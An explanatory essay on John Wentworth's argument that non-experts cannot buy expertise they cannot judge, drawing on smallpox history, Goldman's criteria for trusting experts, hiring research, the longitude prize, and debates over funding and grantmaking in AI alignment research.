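# "What Money Cannot Buy": John Wentworth's argument about judging expertise

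## What the post argues

In "What Money Cannot Buy", John Wentworth argues that a buyer who cannot judge expert work also cannot tell the people who can do it from the people who only claim to. He posted the essay in early February 2020 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth had left a job as a data scientist in about 2018 and went on to do research in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The essay's examples come from software, car design and smallpox, but the same problem has since come up in disputes over who should get grants for alignment research and whether AI systems could take over that research.

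A "buyer" here is anyone who pays for expert work, such as a patient, an employer, a donor or a government. A "claimant" is anyone who offers such work, whether or not they can do it.

### The design paradox

Wentworth starts from a passage in *Great Hackers* (2004) by Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor. Graham was trying to explain why American cars are ugly. He argued that a car company needs a great designer to make beautiful cars, but an executive without taste cannot pick one. Judging a portfolio takes taste, and awards and past jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. Graham called this the design paradox. He advised people who want to manage programmers without being programmers to "give up".

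Wentworth is sure about software, though not about the cars. He thinks a startup with no programmer among its founders will usually produce bad software, because the founders cannot tell a good engineer from the many mediocre ones. He also worked with a chief executive who was good at interface design, and saw better results there than elsewhere, but good design is mostly invisible to people who do not know what to look for. He bases both cases on his own experience.

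On security, Wentworth relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He presents Yudkowsky's view as a rule that nobody can build a secure product with novel requirements unless a security expert is among the founders. The original claim is a little narrower. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral, a fictional security professional, makes the claim while advising an investor in a drone company. Coral is referring to systems so new that their builders must invent their own best practices. Coral thinks a cautious programmer using off-the-shelf software might not do too badly with a simple internet-connected system.

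Coral also credits the hiring problem to Graham by name. If Samsung tried to hire another Steve Jobs, it would get a man in a suit who was good at imitating Jobs in front of a chief executive who could not tell the difference. So Yudkowsky's security case applies Graham's argument to another field and is not independent evidence for the design paradox. Coral does say that the investor could back a project whose leader is endorsed by Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert. That only helps an investor who has some reason to trust Schneier, but it is easier to look up a public reputation than to recognize a talent for security.

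Later in his essay, Graham concedes that even programmers cannot spot a good programmer on meeting one, a point Wentworth does not take up. Graham at first thought Trevor Blackwell was a complete idiot, but later came to rate him as a great hacker. Programmers have to work together on something difficult to tell who is good, whereas everyone can see who is fastest in a hundred-metre race within ten seconds. If Graham is right, the buyer needs both expertise and a look at the claimant's performance, in a form that reveals how good it is.

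Wentworth draws a general pattern from these cases. In some fields, outsiders find it hard to judge performance, and many people claim to be experts, some of whom sincerely believe it. A buyer in such a field who is not already an expert cannot get good performance, however much they spend.

The usual defence of watching for liars fails against fake experts who are sincere. Offering more money does not help either, because it attracts everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that one claimant in a hundred can do the job and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The buyer has a 1% chance of hiring the right person at a salary of $100,000, and the same chance at $1 million if the higher salary attracts real and fake experts in the same proportion.

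Wentworth argues that buyers can't avoid the problem by becoming experts before they hire, because people who sell snake oil will also sell lessons in making it. Choosing a teacher means choosing an expert, which is what the buyer couldn't do in the first place. People learning smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century faced the same difficulty. Bennett (2020), in *Fire with Fire*, describes the Suttons, a family of inoculators with an excellent record, who trained other practitioners and had sixty-two accredited associates by 1768. English newspapers of the time ran a joke about a rival, a sow-gelder and supposedly the most fashionable inoculator of all, who took pupils at two shillings and sixpence a head. However, a student who practises can sometimes see whether the method works, whoever taught it, and Wentworth's own closing advice is to go and try things.

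### The farmer and the king

Wentworth's main example is from 1774, when smallpox had reached Dorset, in the south-west of England. Benjamin Jesty, a farmer at Yetminster, feared for his family but not for himself, because he had already had cowpox, a mild disease that people caught from milking infected cows. People in dairy country believed that cowpox protected against smallpox. Jesty took his wife and two sons to a farm with an infected cow and used a needle to scratch matter from its sores into their arms. The boys had mild reactions. His wife's arm became badly inflamed, but she recovered, and the sons were later exposed to smallpox without catching it. The medical review *Two centuries of vaccination* counts this as the first recorded vaccination, although a German named Jobst Bose reportedly did something similar in 1769. Edward Jenner, who gets most of the credit, began his experiments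 in 1796.

Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May 1774. Wentworth writes that the king had the wealth of a major government and the most respected doctors in Europe, but could not buy the knowledge of how to prevent the disease, which a dairy farmer named Jesty had. If the king had offered a huge reward for protection, Jesty would have been competing with many faith healers and snake-oil sellers, and the court physicians would probably have warned the king against him.

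The story omits that a good protection against smallpox was already for sale. Inoculation meant putting matter from a smallpox sore into a small cut, which usually gave the patient a mild case and then immunity. It could kill, and the patient could infect others. Bennett reports that in 1755 the Smallpox Hospital in London compared a death rate of about one in seven among people who caught the disease with one death in its 593 inoculations, a roughly 85-fold difference. The Suttons reportedly lost six patients in 55,000 between 1760 and 1767. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used life tables to analyse the risks, and told the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1760 that princes should favour inoculation even if it killed one patient in nine. His colleague d'Alembert objected that a child might never catch smallpox, so parents could reasonably balk at an immediate risk for an uncertain later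 benefit.

Louis knew about inoculation. In 1756 his cousin, the Duke of Orléans, asked for permission to inoculate his two children, and the king neither approved nor forbade it. Doe (2022), in *The Politics of the Bagatelle*, traces Louis's resistance partly to his dislike of an English practice and partly to his mistaken belief that he was immune because he had survived smallpox as a teenager. From his sickbed he reportedly said, "If I hadn't had smallpox at eighteen, I would think I had it now!" So Louis was not trying to choose among people who claimed expertise.

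In desperation, the king's doctors found a competent man, Robert Sutton junior, one of the same Suttons, who ran an inoculation house outside Paris. By then the king already had the disease that inoculation prevents, and he died on 10 May. Louis XVI and his two younger brothers, the entire line of succession, were inoculated on 18 June, according to History News Network. The family had changed its view of its own danger, though the published figures were the same as in April.

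Two other monarchs with no medical training had successfully bought inoculation in 1768. Maria Theresa of Austria had her ambassador in London make enquiries and obtain a testimonial from leading British physicians. The doctor he recruited, Jan Ingenhousz, spent the summer inoculating charity children near the palace before she let him treat her family. Catherine the Great hired Thomas Dimsdale for herself and her heir, and paid him £10,000 plus £500 a year. Money did buy expertise in these cases, I think because anyone can see whether an inoculated child is alive a month later.

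Reliable advice on inoculation was harder to buy in France. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris, a law court, banned the practice pending approval from the faculties of medicine and theology. A medical committee of twelve then produced two opposing reports. The ban had ended by 1768, but a layman who asked the official experts in those years would have heard both answers, and this part of the history fits Wentworth's argument.

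The cowpox method fits the argument less neatly. It was safer than inoculation because it did not give the patient smallpox, yet neither empress bought it, despite her money and good advisers. But Jesty was not offering it to anyone. He did not publicise what he had done, and his neighbours abused him for it. According to a 1798 letter printed in *The Evidence Relative to Dr. Jenner's Petition*, cowpox was well known in Dorset and the surrounding counties, but dairymen kept it as secret as possible because it cast doubt on the cleanliness of their produce. The best evidence for Jesty's method also came years later, when his sons were exposed to smallpox and stayed well, so even a perfect judge of experts would have had little to go on in May 1774.

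It was possible to test whether cowpox protected people from smallpox. According to the same letter, a man inoculated seven children with smallpox, five of whom had earlier caught cowpox on purpose by handling infected udders. Only the other two became ill. A king could have paid for a hundred such trials if anyone had told him there was a question to ask.

Louis's history is a better example for Wentworth than Jesty's. The king relied on a diagnosis from his youth that he could not check, and his fatal illness proved it wrong.

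### A strong and a weak reading

The post can be read as claiming that non-experts can never buy expertise, or only that they can't buy it when they can't judge the results. Maria Theresa is a counterexample to the stronger claim but not the weaker one, because she could see the results of what she was buying.

Parts of Wentworth's post support the strong reading and parts support the weak one. His reminder that nothing fully substitutes for being an expert oneself, which he labels the main message, fits the strong reading. The pattern he describes fits the weak reading, because its opening condition limits it to fields where outsiders find performance hard to judge. He also contradicts the strong reading when he remarks that telling which of several supposed experts is right is often easier than working everything out from first principles, and that reading a single web comic about passwords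 is enough to expose a surprising number of bad security experts.

Wentworth argues that outsiders cannot buy performance because they find it hard to judge. But people sometimes succeed at hard things, and a buyer who judges somewhat better than chance is more likely to find a real expert than one who guesses. The conclusion therefore requires fake experts to be so numerous or so convincing that they overwhelm a partly reliable check.

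The weak reading still matters, because a buyer may not know which kind of field he is in. The head of the drone company in the MIRI dialogue does not realise he lacks a skill, so he has no reason to look for someone who has it.

### Money as nitrogen

Wentworth returned to the argument on 3 November 2020 in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, where both readings appear in consecutive sentences. He writes, "When non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise," and then, without the condition, "Knowledge cannot be outsourced; we must understand things ourselves."

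The new idea in this companion essay is the bottleneck. Wentworth explains it with the Haber process, which makes ammonia by combining one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Six grams of hydrogen react with 28 grams of nitrogen to make 34 grams of ammonia. A factory with six grams of hydrogen and a thousand tons of nitrogen also gets 34 grams. Hydrogen is the bottleneck, so adding more nitrogen doesn't produce more ammonia.

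In the analogy, money corresponds to nitrogen. A poor person may know what to do but be unable to pay for it, while as wealth grows, the limit becomes whatever money cannot buy. Wentworth's example is Jeff Bezos, who could spend a billion dollars on curing cancer. Wentworth thinks some way of spending it would probably work within five years, but if anyone knows that way, Bezos cannot tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to. The analogy depends on the February post's claim that money does not convert into knowledge, because a factory that could trade spare nitrogen for hydrogen would never run short of hydrogen.

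The cancer example also conflates two problems. Someone may already have the answer, but Bezos cannot recognise them, which is the problem the February post describes. Or nobody may have the answer yet, in which case more research is needed. Money can pay for that, though the funder must still choose the researchers.

From his own experience and that of people he knows, Wentworth guesses that knowledge starts to become the limit at an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He says this is why he quit data science.

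One LessWrong reviewer at first found the companion essay trivial, since anything can be a bottleneck in some circumstances, but then repeated its title about a dozen times when explaining career decisions or arguing over strategy. Another pointed out that the title claims more than parts of the text do. The title implies that, past some level of wealth, knowledge is the usual or only bottleneck. The ammonia example supports only the claim that something other than money can be the bottleneck, which could equally be time or a regulator's permission.

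### Reception

These assessments come from LessWrong's annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. In *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, the site's team said the review was meant to take stock of progress on the site and to give writers reward and feedback. *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the posts that received enough votes, also includes the companion essay.

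"What Money Cannot Buy" went through the same review, and one reviewer noted that readers cannot check the post by its own standard. Wentworth claims expertise in judging expertise, and if he is right, his readers have trouble evaluating such claims. Their favourable votes are then not much better evidence than the design awards that Graham told buyers to ignore.

The objection is most convincing against the strong reading. On the weak reading, readers can check the parts of the post that leave a visible record, such as the smallpox story. They don't need medical training to find out that Louis XV thought he was immune, though they do have to trust a historian.

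## How a non-expert can check a claimed expert

On the weak reading, a buyer's chance of finding a real expert depends on the quality of their check. A check is any test applied to claimants, such as reviewing their credentials or track record, or giving them a trial task. Suppose 1,000 people claim they can do a job and 10 of them can. The buyer's check passes 90% of the real experts and 30% of the fakes (its false-pass rate). Nine real experts and 297 fakes pass, so a buyer who picks at random from those who passed has about a 3% chance of getting a real expert.

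Suppose the buyer offers a much larger reward and 10,000 people apply, but still only 10 can do the job. The chance falls to 0.3%, because the extra money attracted only fakes. The buyer does better by keeping the original 1,000 claimants and improving the check.

| Claimants | Check | Real experts who pass | Fakes who pass | Share who are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One weak check | 9 | 297 | 3% |
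| 10,000 | One weak check | 9 | 2,997 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | Two independent weak checks | 8 | 89 | 8% |
| 1,000 | Direct test of results, false-pass rate 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of claimants who are real, *s* the share of real experts who pass and *f* the false-pass rate, then

share of passers who are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The rule is easier to use with odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a claimant is a real expert by *s*/*f*. The weak check multiplies them by 3 and the direct test by 900, regardless of the salary offered. So money helps if it buys a better check, such as a longer trial, but can do harm if it only brings in more applicants.

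Combining weak checks can help. Six independent ones would raise the share of real experts among those who pass to about 88%, but they would also reject almost half of the real experts. Finding six independent checks is difficult. If the same fluent, well-connected fakes pass every check, the later checks don't screen out any more fakes than the first.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers have discussed the same problem as a question about deference, which means adopting an expert's judgment without being able to assess the reasons for it. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can lack the expert's reasons and still have reasons to think the expert's are good. He listed five places to look for them:

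- the arguments that rival experts make for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether the technical claims in a debate are true. But if one side answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks that is some sign that the first side knows more. He admits that a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

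Counting experts is less useful than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is usually right, so is each follower, but asking a second follower gives the novice no new evidence. More exactly, if expert X believes a claim, Y's agreement adds something only when

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

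Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right if Y agrees with X equally often whether X is right or wrong, even if that is only 40% of the time. This is the independence condition from the worked example. Credentials have the same weakness, because the people who award them tend to pass students who have learned what they themselves believe.

An outsider can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can use that finding to discount a company's study, although they can't use it to work out which drug to take.

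Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. Novices can use them, even though judging past answers seems to take expertise too, because some questions are hard to answer in advance but easy to check later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, when countless wrong answers are possible, is probably not guessing. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

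Wentworth suggests some checks, most of which fall under two of Goldman's headings. Reading what rival experts say about each other is a check on arguments. Looking at incentives, preferring people with skin in the game (who lose something if they are wrong) and listening to hobbyists are checks on interests. These are good at catching liars, but Wentworth's harder case is the sincere fake expert. A hobbyist has no customers to mislead and may still be badly wrong. Jesty risked his wife and sons, but a sincere quack might have done the same. Skin in the game helps more once bad judgment has had time to ruin those who have it, and then it is a kind of track record.

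In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use Goldman's list where they most need it. For example, telling whether climate scientists agree for good reasons or out of groupthink requires knowing how much they ought to rely on each other, which takes expertise. Even a mechanic's track record is only a partial guide. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources will extend that misplaced trust.

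Levy is mainly concerned with disputes that persist, and he points out that disputes tend not to persist when there is an easily read track record. His examples are therefore unusually hard. Someone choosing a roofer doesn't face an organised campaign to confuse them about whether the roof leaks. But a buyer who does face such a campaign should expect fake experts to have prepared for the obvious checks.

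### Fields where it takes an expert to find one

Track records need results that outsiders can recognise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces such results and "subtle" if it doesn't. Axe-throwing is obvious, because anyone can ask a claimed expert to throw an axe and see whether it hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious, because planes rarely crash, which gives passengers reason to trust the profession's licences. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it and the public can see whether reactors work, so outsiders can trust the physicists indirectly.

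A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. If he is right about aesthetics, Graham's car executive is on an island when judging beauty, since sales figures show only whether people bought the car. Nguyen also describes fields, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, that outsiders could check in principle but, for some years, not in practice.

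Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even on an island. The opposite conclusion assumes that people are either complete novices, who can't find an expert, or full experts, who don't need one. But most people who ask for moral or musical advice already know something. If an adviser keeps giving a student arguments that the student, on reflection, finds better than their own, the student has good reason to think the adviser knows more.

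A partial expert's mistakes can affect their choice of adviser. Somebody with slightly bad judgment may pick an adviser with similar faults, learn from that adviser, and then have worse judgment when choosing the next one. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and nobody in it has to be lazy or dishonest. In Wentworth's terms, it can happen to someone who tries to escape the problem by taking lessons.

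### How well the checks work

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested whether people who are bad at something can recognise others who are good at it. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, and had each grade five other students' tests. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom group, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The weaker students misjudged each test by about three and a half questions, roughly twice as much as the stronger ones.

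The paper is better known for a different finding, that poor performers greatly overrate themselves, and critics have attacked the statistics behind it. In the logic study, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at the 62nd, while those in the top quarter scored at the 86th and guessed the 68th. Fortune (2023) published the objection that comparing people's guesses with their rank exaggerates the error at the bottom. If every student had guessed about the 65th percentile, whatever their ability, the results would have looked much the same, so they may only show that people have little idea where they rank.

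This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the grading result, which compares the grades a student gave with other people's scores. But the experiment had only 36 students, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. It also supports the weak reading of Wentworth better than the strong one, because the poor grammarians were worse judges but still did better than chance.

Laypeople also beat chance at judging whether published research holds up. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate to judge whether each of 27 well-known findings had held up when other researchers tried to reproduce it. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. If 67% applied equally to sound and unsound findings,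 a favorable judgment would multiply the odds that a finding is sound by about 2, which is less than the weak check in the worked example. To improve from 59% to 67%, the laypeople relied on someone else to assess the statistics.

Researchers did well on a similar task when they had money at stake. In a market on 21 social-science experiments, each trader got $100 to bet on which results would replicate. According to The Living Library, the traders expected 63% to replicate and 62% did, and they gave better odds to the 13 that replicated than to the 8 that didn't. Money did buy a better check here, but the organisers had to recruit people who knew the field and then run the replications to settle the bets.

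Experts do much worse when there is no way to settle who is right. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 scientists review 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different ones. All 25 projects had eventually won funding, though, so the study shows that reviewers could not rank good applications, but they might still have spotted a bad one. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the same agency favoured work in their own area but also knew more about its quality, and that the knowledge outweighed the bias. So a funder who excluded everyone close to the subject would probably choose worse.

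Employers have the most data. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring tests predict performance in the job. They argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for a statistical problem, namely that researchers only see the performance of people who were hired. Their new estimates were mostly lower:

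| Hiring test | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.42 between interview scores and performance is useful to a company that hires hundreds of people, but it is too weak to pick out one rare expert. If both follow a bell curve, an employer who interviews 1,000 people and keeps the top 300 would keep about seven of the ten best workers. Those seven would be about one in forty of the people kept, which is close to the result of the weak check in the worked example.

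The studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, so in a startup where no manager can program, a test could predict the ratings well and still not pick out good programmers. The manager would also need an expert to write the test of job knowledge, although a company can copy a test from a firm that already has good staff.

### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British government wanted a way for ships to find their longitude, and it didn't know who could provide one. Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method, with the full prize for one accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, a clock would be accurate enough if it kept the home port's time to within two minutes over the whole voyage. Isaac Newton told Parliament that the ship's motion and changes of temperature had so far prevented anyone from making such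 a clock.

John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker and carpenter's son from Lincolnshire, spent decades on the problem. He had some expert support, including a loan from George Graham, a leading London clockmaker, and grants from the Board of Longitude, which administered the prize. In the winter of 1761–62, his son took Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, to Jamaica. By the Harrisons' calculation, it was about five seconds off on arrival.

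The Board did not accept the result. Every watch gains or loses a little each day, and a navigator who knows the rate can correct for it, but the Harrisons had not agreed a rate with the Board before sailing. Nobody knew Jamaica's longitude precisely enough, and a single good result might have been luck. These were reasonable objections, and a second trial answered them. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was about 39 seconds out, an error of about ten miles when the limit was thirty.

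The dispute then moved to whether the watch met the terms of the 1714 Act, which required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea". The Board doubted that one watch that had taken years to build was enough. Parliament agreed to pay half the prize once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once further watches proved as good. Harrison also complained about Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who favoured a rival method based on the Moon's position. Maskelyne had helped to determine the longitude of Barbados for the trial, and he later joined the Board. Harrison got his last large payment from Parliament in 1773, when he was 80.

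The voyages let officials who could not build a watch find out that Harrison's kept time. But the voyages could not show whether other makers could copy the watch at a price the navy would pay, so the government went back to asking experts about that, including one with a competing method.

### Learning the field yourself

Wentworth's final remedy is for the buyer to become an expert. He returned to this idea in *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (2025), which begins by recalling Jesty and Louis XV. King power is the ability to get other people to do things, and Wentworth thinks most of it is fake, like marching at the front of a parade that has already chosen its route. If a king asks for something that isn't on the market, nobody knows how to get it for him. Wizard power is the ability to do things oneself, such as welding, writing code or editing the genes of bacteria. Wentworth planned to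 start small, with better trousers and a sturdier toothbrush.

The comments on the toothbrush show how much a beginner can miss. One reader pointed out that brushing hard damages teeth and gums, so a tougher brush would make things worse. Another, who had spent two years designing an electric toothbrush, said that factories attach bristles only for orders of at least 100,000. That team had made its one working prototype by gluing in bristles from other brushes.

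A commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more general objection. The commenter accepted that curing ageing may well require more technical knowledge, but called it "absurd" to say that one person can best help by learning every relevant science, because people can specialise. Wentworth replied that he had read a fair amount about ageing research and did think learning all the relevant fields was now the best way to improve the chances of a cure. The commenter answered that most of the credit would probably go to narrow specialists, and much of the rest to people who used broad knowledge to improve the overall strategy.

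Another reader worried about becoming a dabbler who starts projects that a real expert would know were hopeless. Wentworth replied that there were "major loopholes". Factories save money by making one thing in huge numbers. 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines cost more per item but can make almost anything, so they are worth learning for someone who wants to do many different things. This is a fair answer for workshop skills, but it is less clear what the equivalent of a 3D printer would be in medicine or law.

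The specialisation objection is a strong argument against learning to do everything, but a buyer only has to learn enough to choose an expert. Kruger and Dunning's fourth study suggests that this can sometimes be quick. They gave half of 140 students about ten minutes' training in a type of logic puzzle, and those students became better at telling which of their own earlier answers were wrong. But the puzzles had definite right answers, and in a field without them, a self-taught buyer may just be entering what Nguyen calls an echo chamber.

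Even that much study takes time, and a person who needs a surgeon, a lawyer and a roofer can't do it for all three. It makes most sense when there is no track record to check. A patient can ask how a surgeon's previous operations turned out, but a donor who wants to fund a cure for ageing has no past successes to look at, because nobody has cured it yet.

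## Funding and hiring in AI alignment

People who fund AI alignment research have few results to judge it by, because much of it concerns AI systems more capable than today's and nobody can yet see whether it works. In the comments on Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a reader asked why so few people were requesting public money for the field. Wentworth answered that he would rather the field had no funding than public funding.

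### The case against public money

The politicians who control public money usually understand nothing about alignment. Wentworth expects them either to spend it for political reasons or to defer to the field's recognised experts. He thinks deferring is unreliable because middling researchers, rather than the best ones, decide which ideas spread through a field. He calls this the median researcher problem. In psychology, the best researchers may have known enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the typical researcher did not, so many findings became famous and later failed to replicate.

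If a government spent $100 billion on alignment, Wentworth would expect a rush of projects that had little to do with alignment except the name. These projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would help decide who got the next grants. Anyone with a useful idea would have to game the system to get funding.

Another commenter doubted that so much money could slow progress, since cancer research would surely achieve less with only 300 people, even if they were perfectly coordinated. In reply, Wentworth imagined cancer research starting out much like the rest of medicine, until a politician declares war on cancer and pours in money. He pointed to a chart showing that cancer treatments pass clinical trials less often than other treatments. He thought a tenfold cut in funding might bring the pass rate back to normal and lose little of the benefit.

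If the number of trials is proportional to funding, a tenth of the funding would produce as many successful treatments only if the pass rate rose tenfold. If the pass rate only tripled, there would be 70% fewer successful treatments. Wentworth accepts that cancer research has made steady progress. He credits this to trials, which provide ground truth, meaning outcomes that show whether the work succeeded regardless of anyone's opinion. He expects alignment to do worse because it has no equivalent.

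When a commenter asked him to name research that public funding would prevent, Wentworth replied with a parable. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who wins his freedom by showing the farmer which tree his gold is buried under. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it, and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Similarly, good research might still happen, but nobody could find it. Wentworth thinks a little bad research does no harm, but a lot of it stops good researchers from finding each other, teaches newcomers the wrong things, and means that an outsider who asks a random expert usually gets a bad answer. In terms of Bayes' rule, it lowers the share of self-described experts who have real expertise and also makes one of the buyer's checks unreliable.

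The median researcher has less influence in some fields than Wentworth's argument suggests. A lab leader with high standards can impose them on the whole lab, and average engineers copy the best ones because anyone can see whose machine works. Wentworth's mechanism is most plausible in what Nguyen calls subtle fields, where outsiders can't recognise a good result.

One commenter offered French mathematics as a counterexample to Wentworth's argument. France has won 13 of 66 Fields medals, while the much larger United States has won 15, and the commenter attributed much of this success to France's many permanent, publicly funded posts. Another replied that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The French example therefore shows that public funding can work well when experts can verify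 the results, even if politicians can't.

Some alignment research gets usable feedback, including experiments on trained AI agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A commenter compared this research with machine learning, a huge and largely publicly funded field that still makes good progress. Wentworth agreed that such work can be useful. But he argued that the worst dangers are the ones that come without warning, because people need little special research to deal with a danger they see coming. If he is right, a field that favors work with the best feedback will neglect the most important problems, and funders can't avoid having to judge expertise by paying only for work they can check.

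Private funders may not be much better judges than governments. One commenter who had talked to several said they mostly relied on superficial markers and seldom went into technical detail. Wentworth defended the private funders of the time by saying they had at least noticed the alignment problem before it became mainstream, which took some understanding. That counts in favour of the early donors, but it doesn't apply to people who start giving now that the problem is mainstream.

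Wentworth was also less sure of his conclusion than his first answer suggests. He was confident that a large injection of "blind funding" would do at most a tenth of the good that simple multiplication implies. But he didn't know whether it would do net harm, unless he also counted its effect in speeding up AI. His preference for no funding therefore depends on a separate claim about AI capabilities, which someone could reject while accepting everything he says about buyers.

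### From too little money to too few grantmakers

Wentworth's post was mainly about a shortage of money. For years, grantmakers, who investigate projects and decide or advise donors which to fund, had told Wentworth that they had money left over after funding everything that looked promising. Then, within a month or two, they began to report that they didn't have enough to fund everything that looked promising. One commenter traced the change to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given money freely and drawn many people into the field before it went bankrupt in 2022.

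Lightspeed Grants, a funding round with $5 million to distribute, received 600 applications asking for about $150 million. These totals don't show how much good work went unfunded, because nobody knew how many of the applications were good. One commenter used a model to estimate that the high-quality requests came to $2–3 million, less than the money available, but with a range from $25,000 to $25 million.

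Even in 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, told another commenter that their bottleneck was a lack of qualified grantmakers. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its budget has grown. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

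Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) argued that AI safety had become limited by the number of people who could judge projects. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected it to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main donor. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

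Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to make the job sound important. His figures also measure how much money a grantmaker handles, and granting a large sum can require little judgment. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, runs on a $36 million grant. A new hire could move more than $30 million just by renewing one grant of that size.

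Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will probably bring more money into the field. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees also plan to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. That fund may do little for alignment grants, because the company intends it for other kinds of giving and will continue to do safety research in-house, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

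Nobody knows how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety. If they gave 5% of it over ten years, that would come to $560 million a year. At Muehlhauser's rates, distributing that much would take six to nineteen new grantmakers.

The shortage could also reverse again, as it did after FTX. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how well the field's funding would survive an 80% fall in the value of the leading AI companies. Those companies' employees hold much of their wealth in AI shares, and Chen suspects that the field's older donors are heavily exposed too.

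### Doubts about the shortage

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, found Muehlhauser's account hard to reconcile with how the Survival and Flourishing Fund works. The fund takes on people from the AI safety community for a month or two to give away millions of dollars, using common-sense judgments about which organisations seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works, grantmaking is easy and Coefficient could do the same, but if grantmaking is too hard for that, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

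Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants donors other than Coefficient, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to review it. He also sometimes had private information that made him doubt the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices. Most of the new staff time on his team would go to planning and to "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker identifies a gap, outlines a project to fill it and recruits a founder. This takes far longer than answering applications, which, as far as he knew, was almost all that the fund did.

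Alexander's dilemma assumes that grantmaking is about equally hard in every case. Part-timers might choose well among established organisations but badly among unknown founders. If established organisations are stuck in Coefficient's queue, quick decisions by part-timers would help them. One commenter suggested that Coefficient should tell the fund why particular applicants had not received funding. That would improve the fund's checks without anyone hiring a grantmaker.

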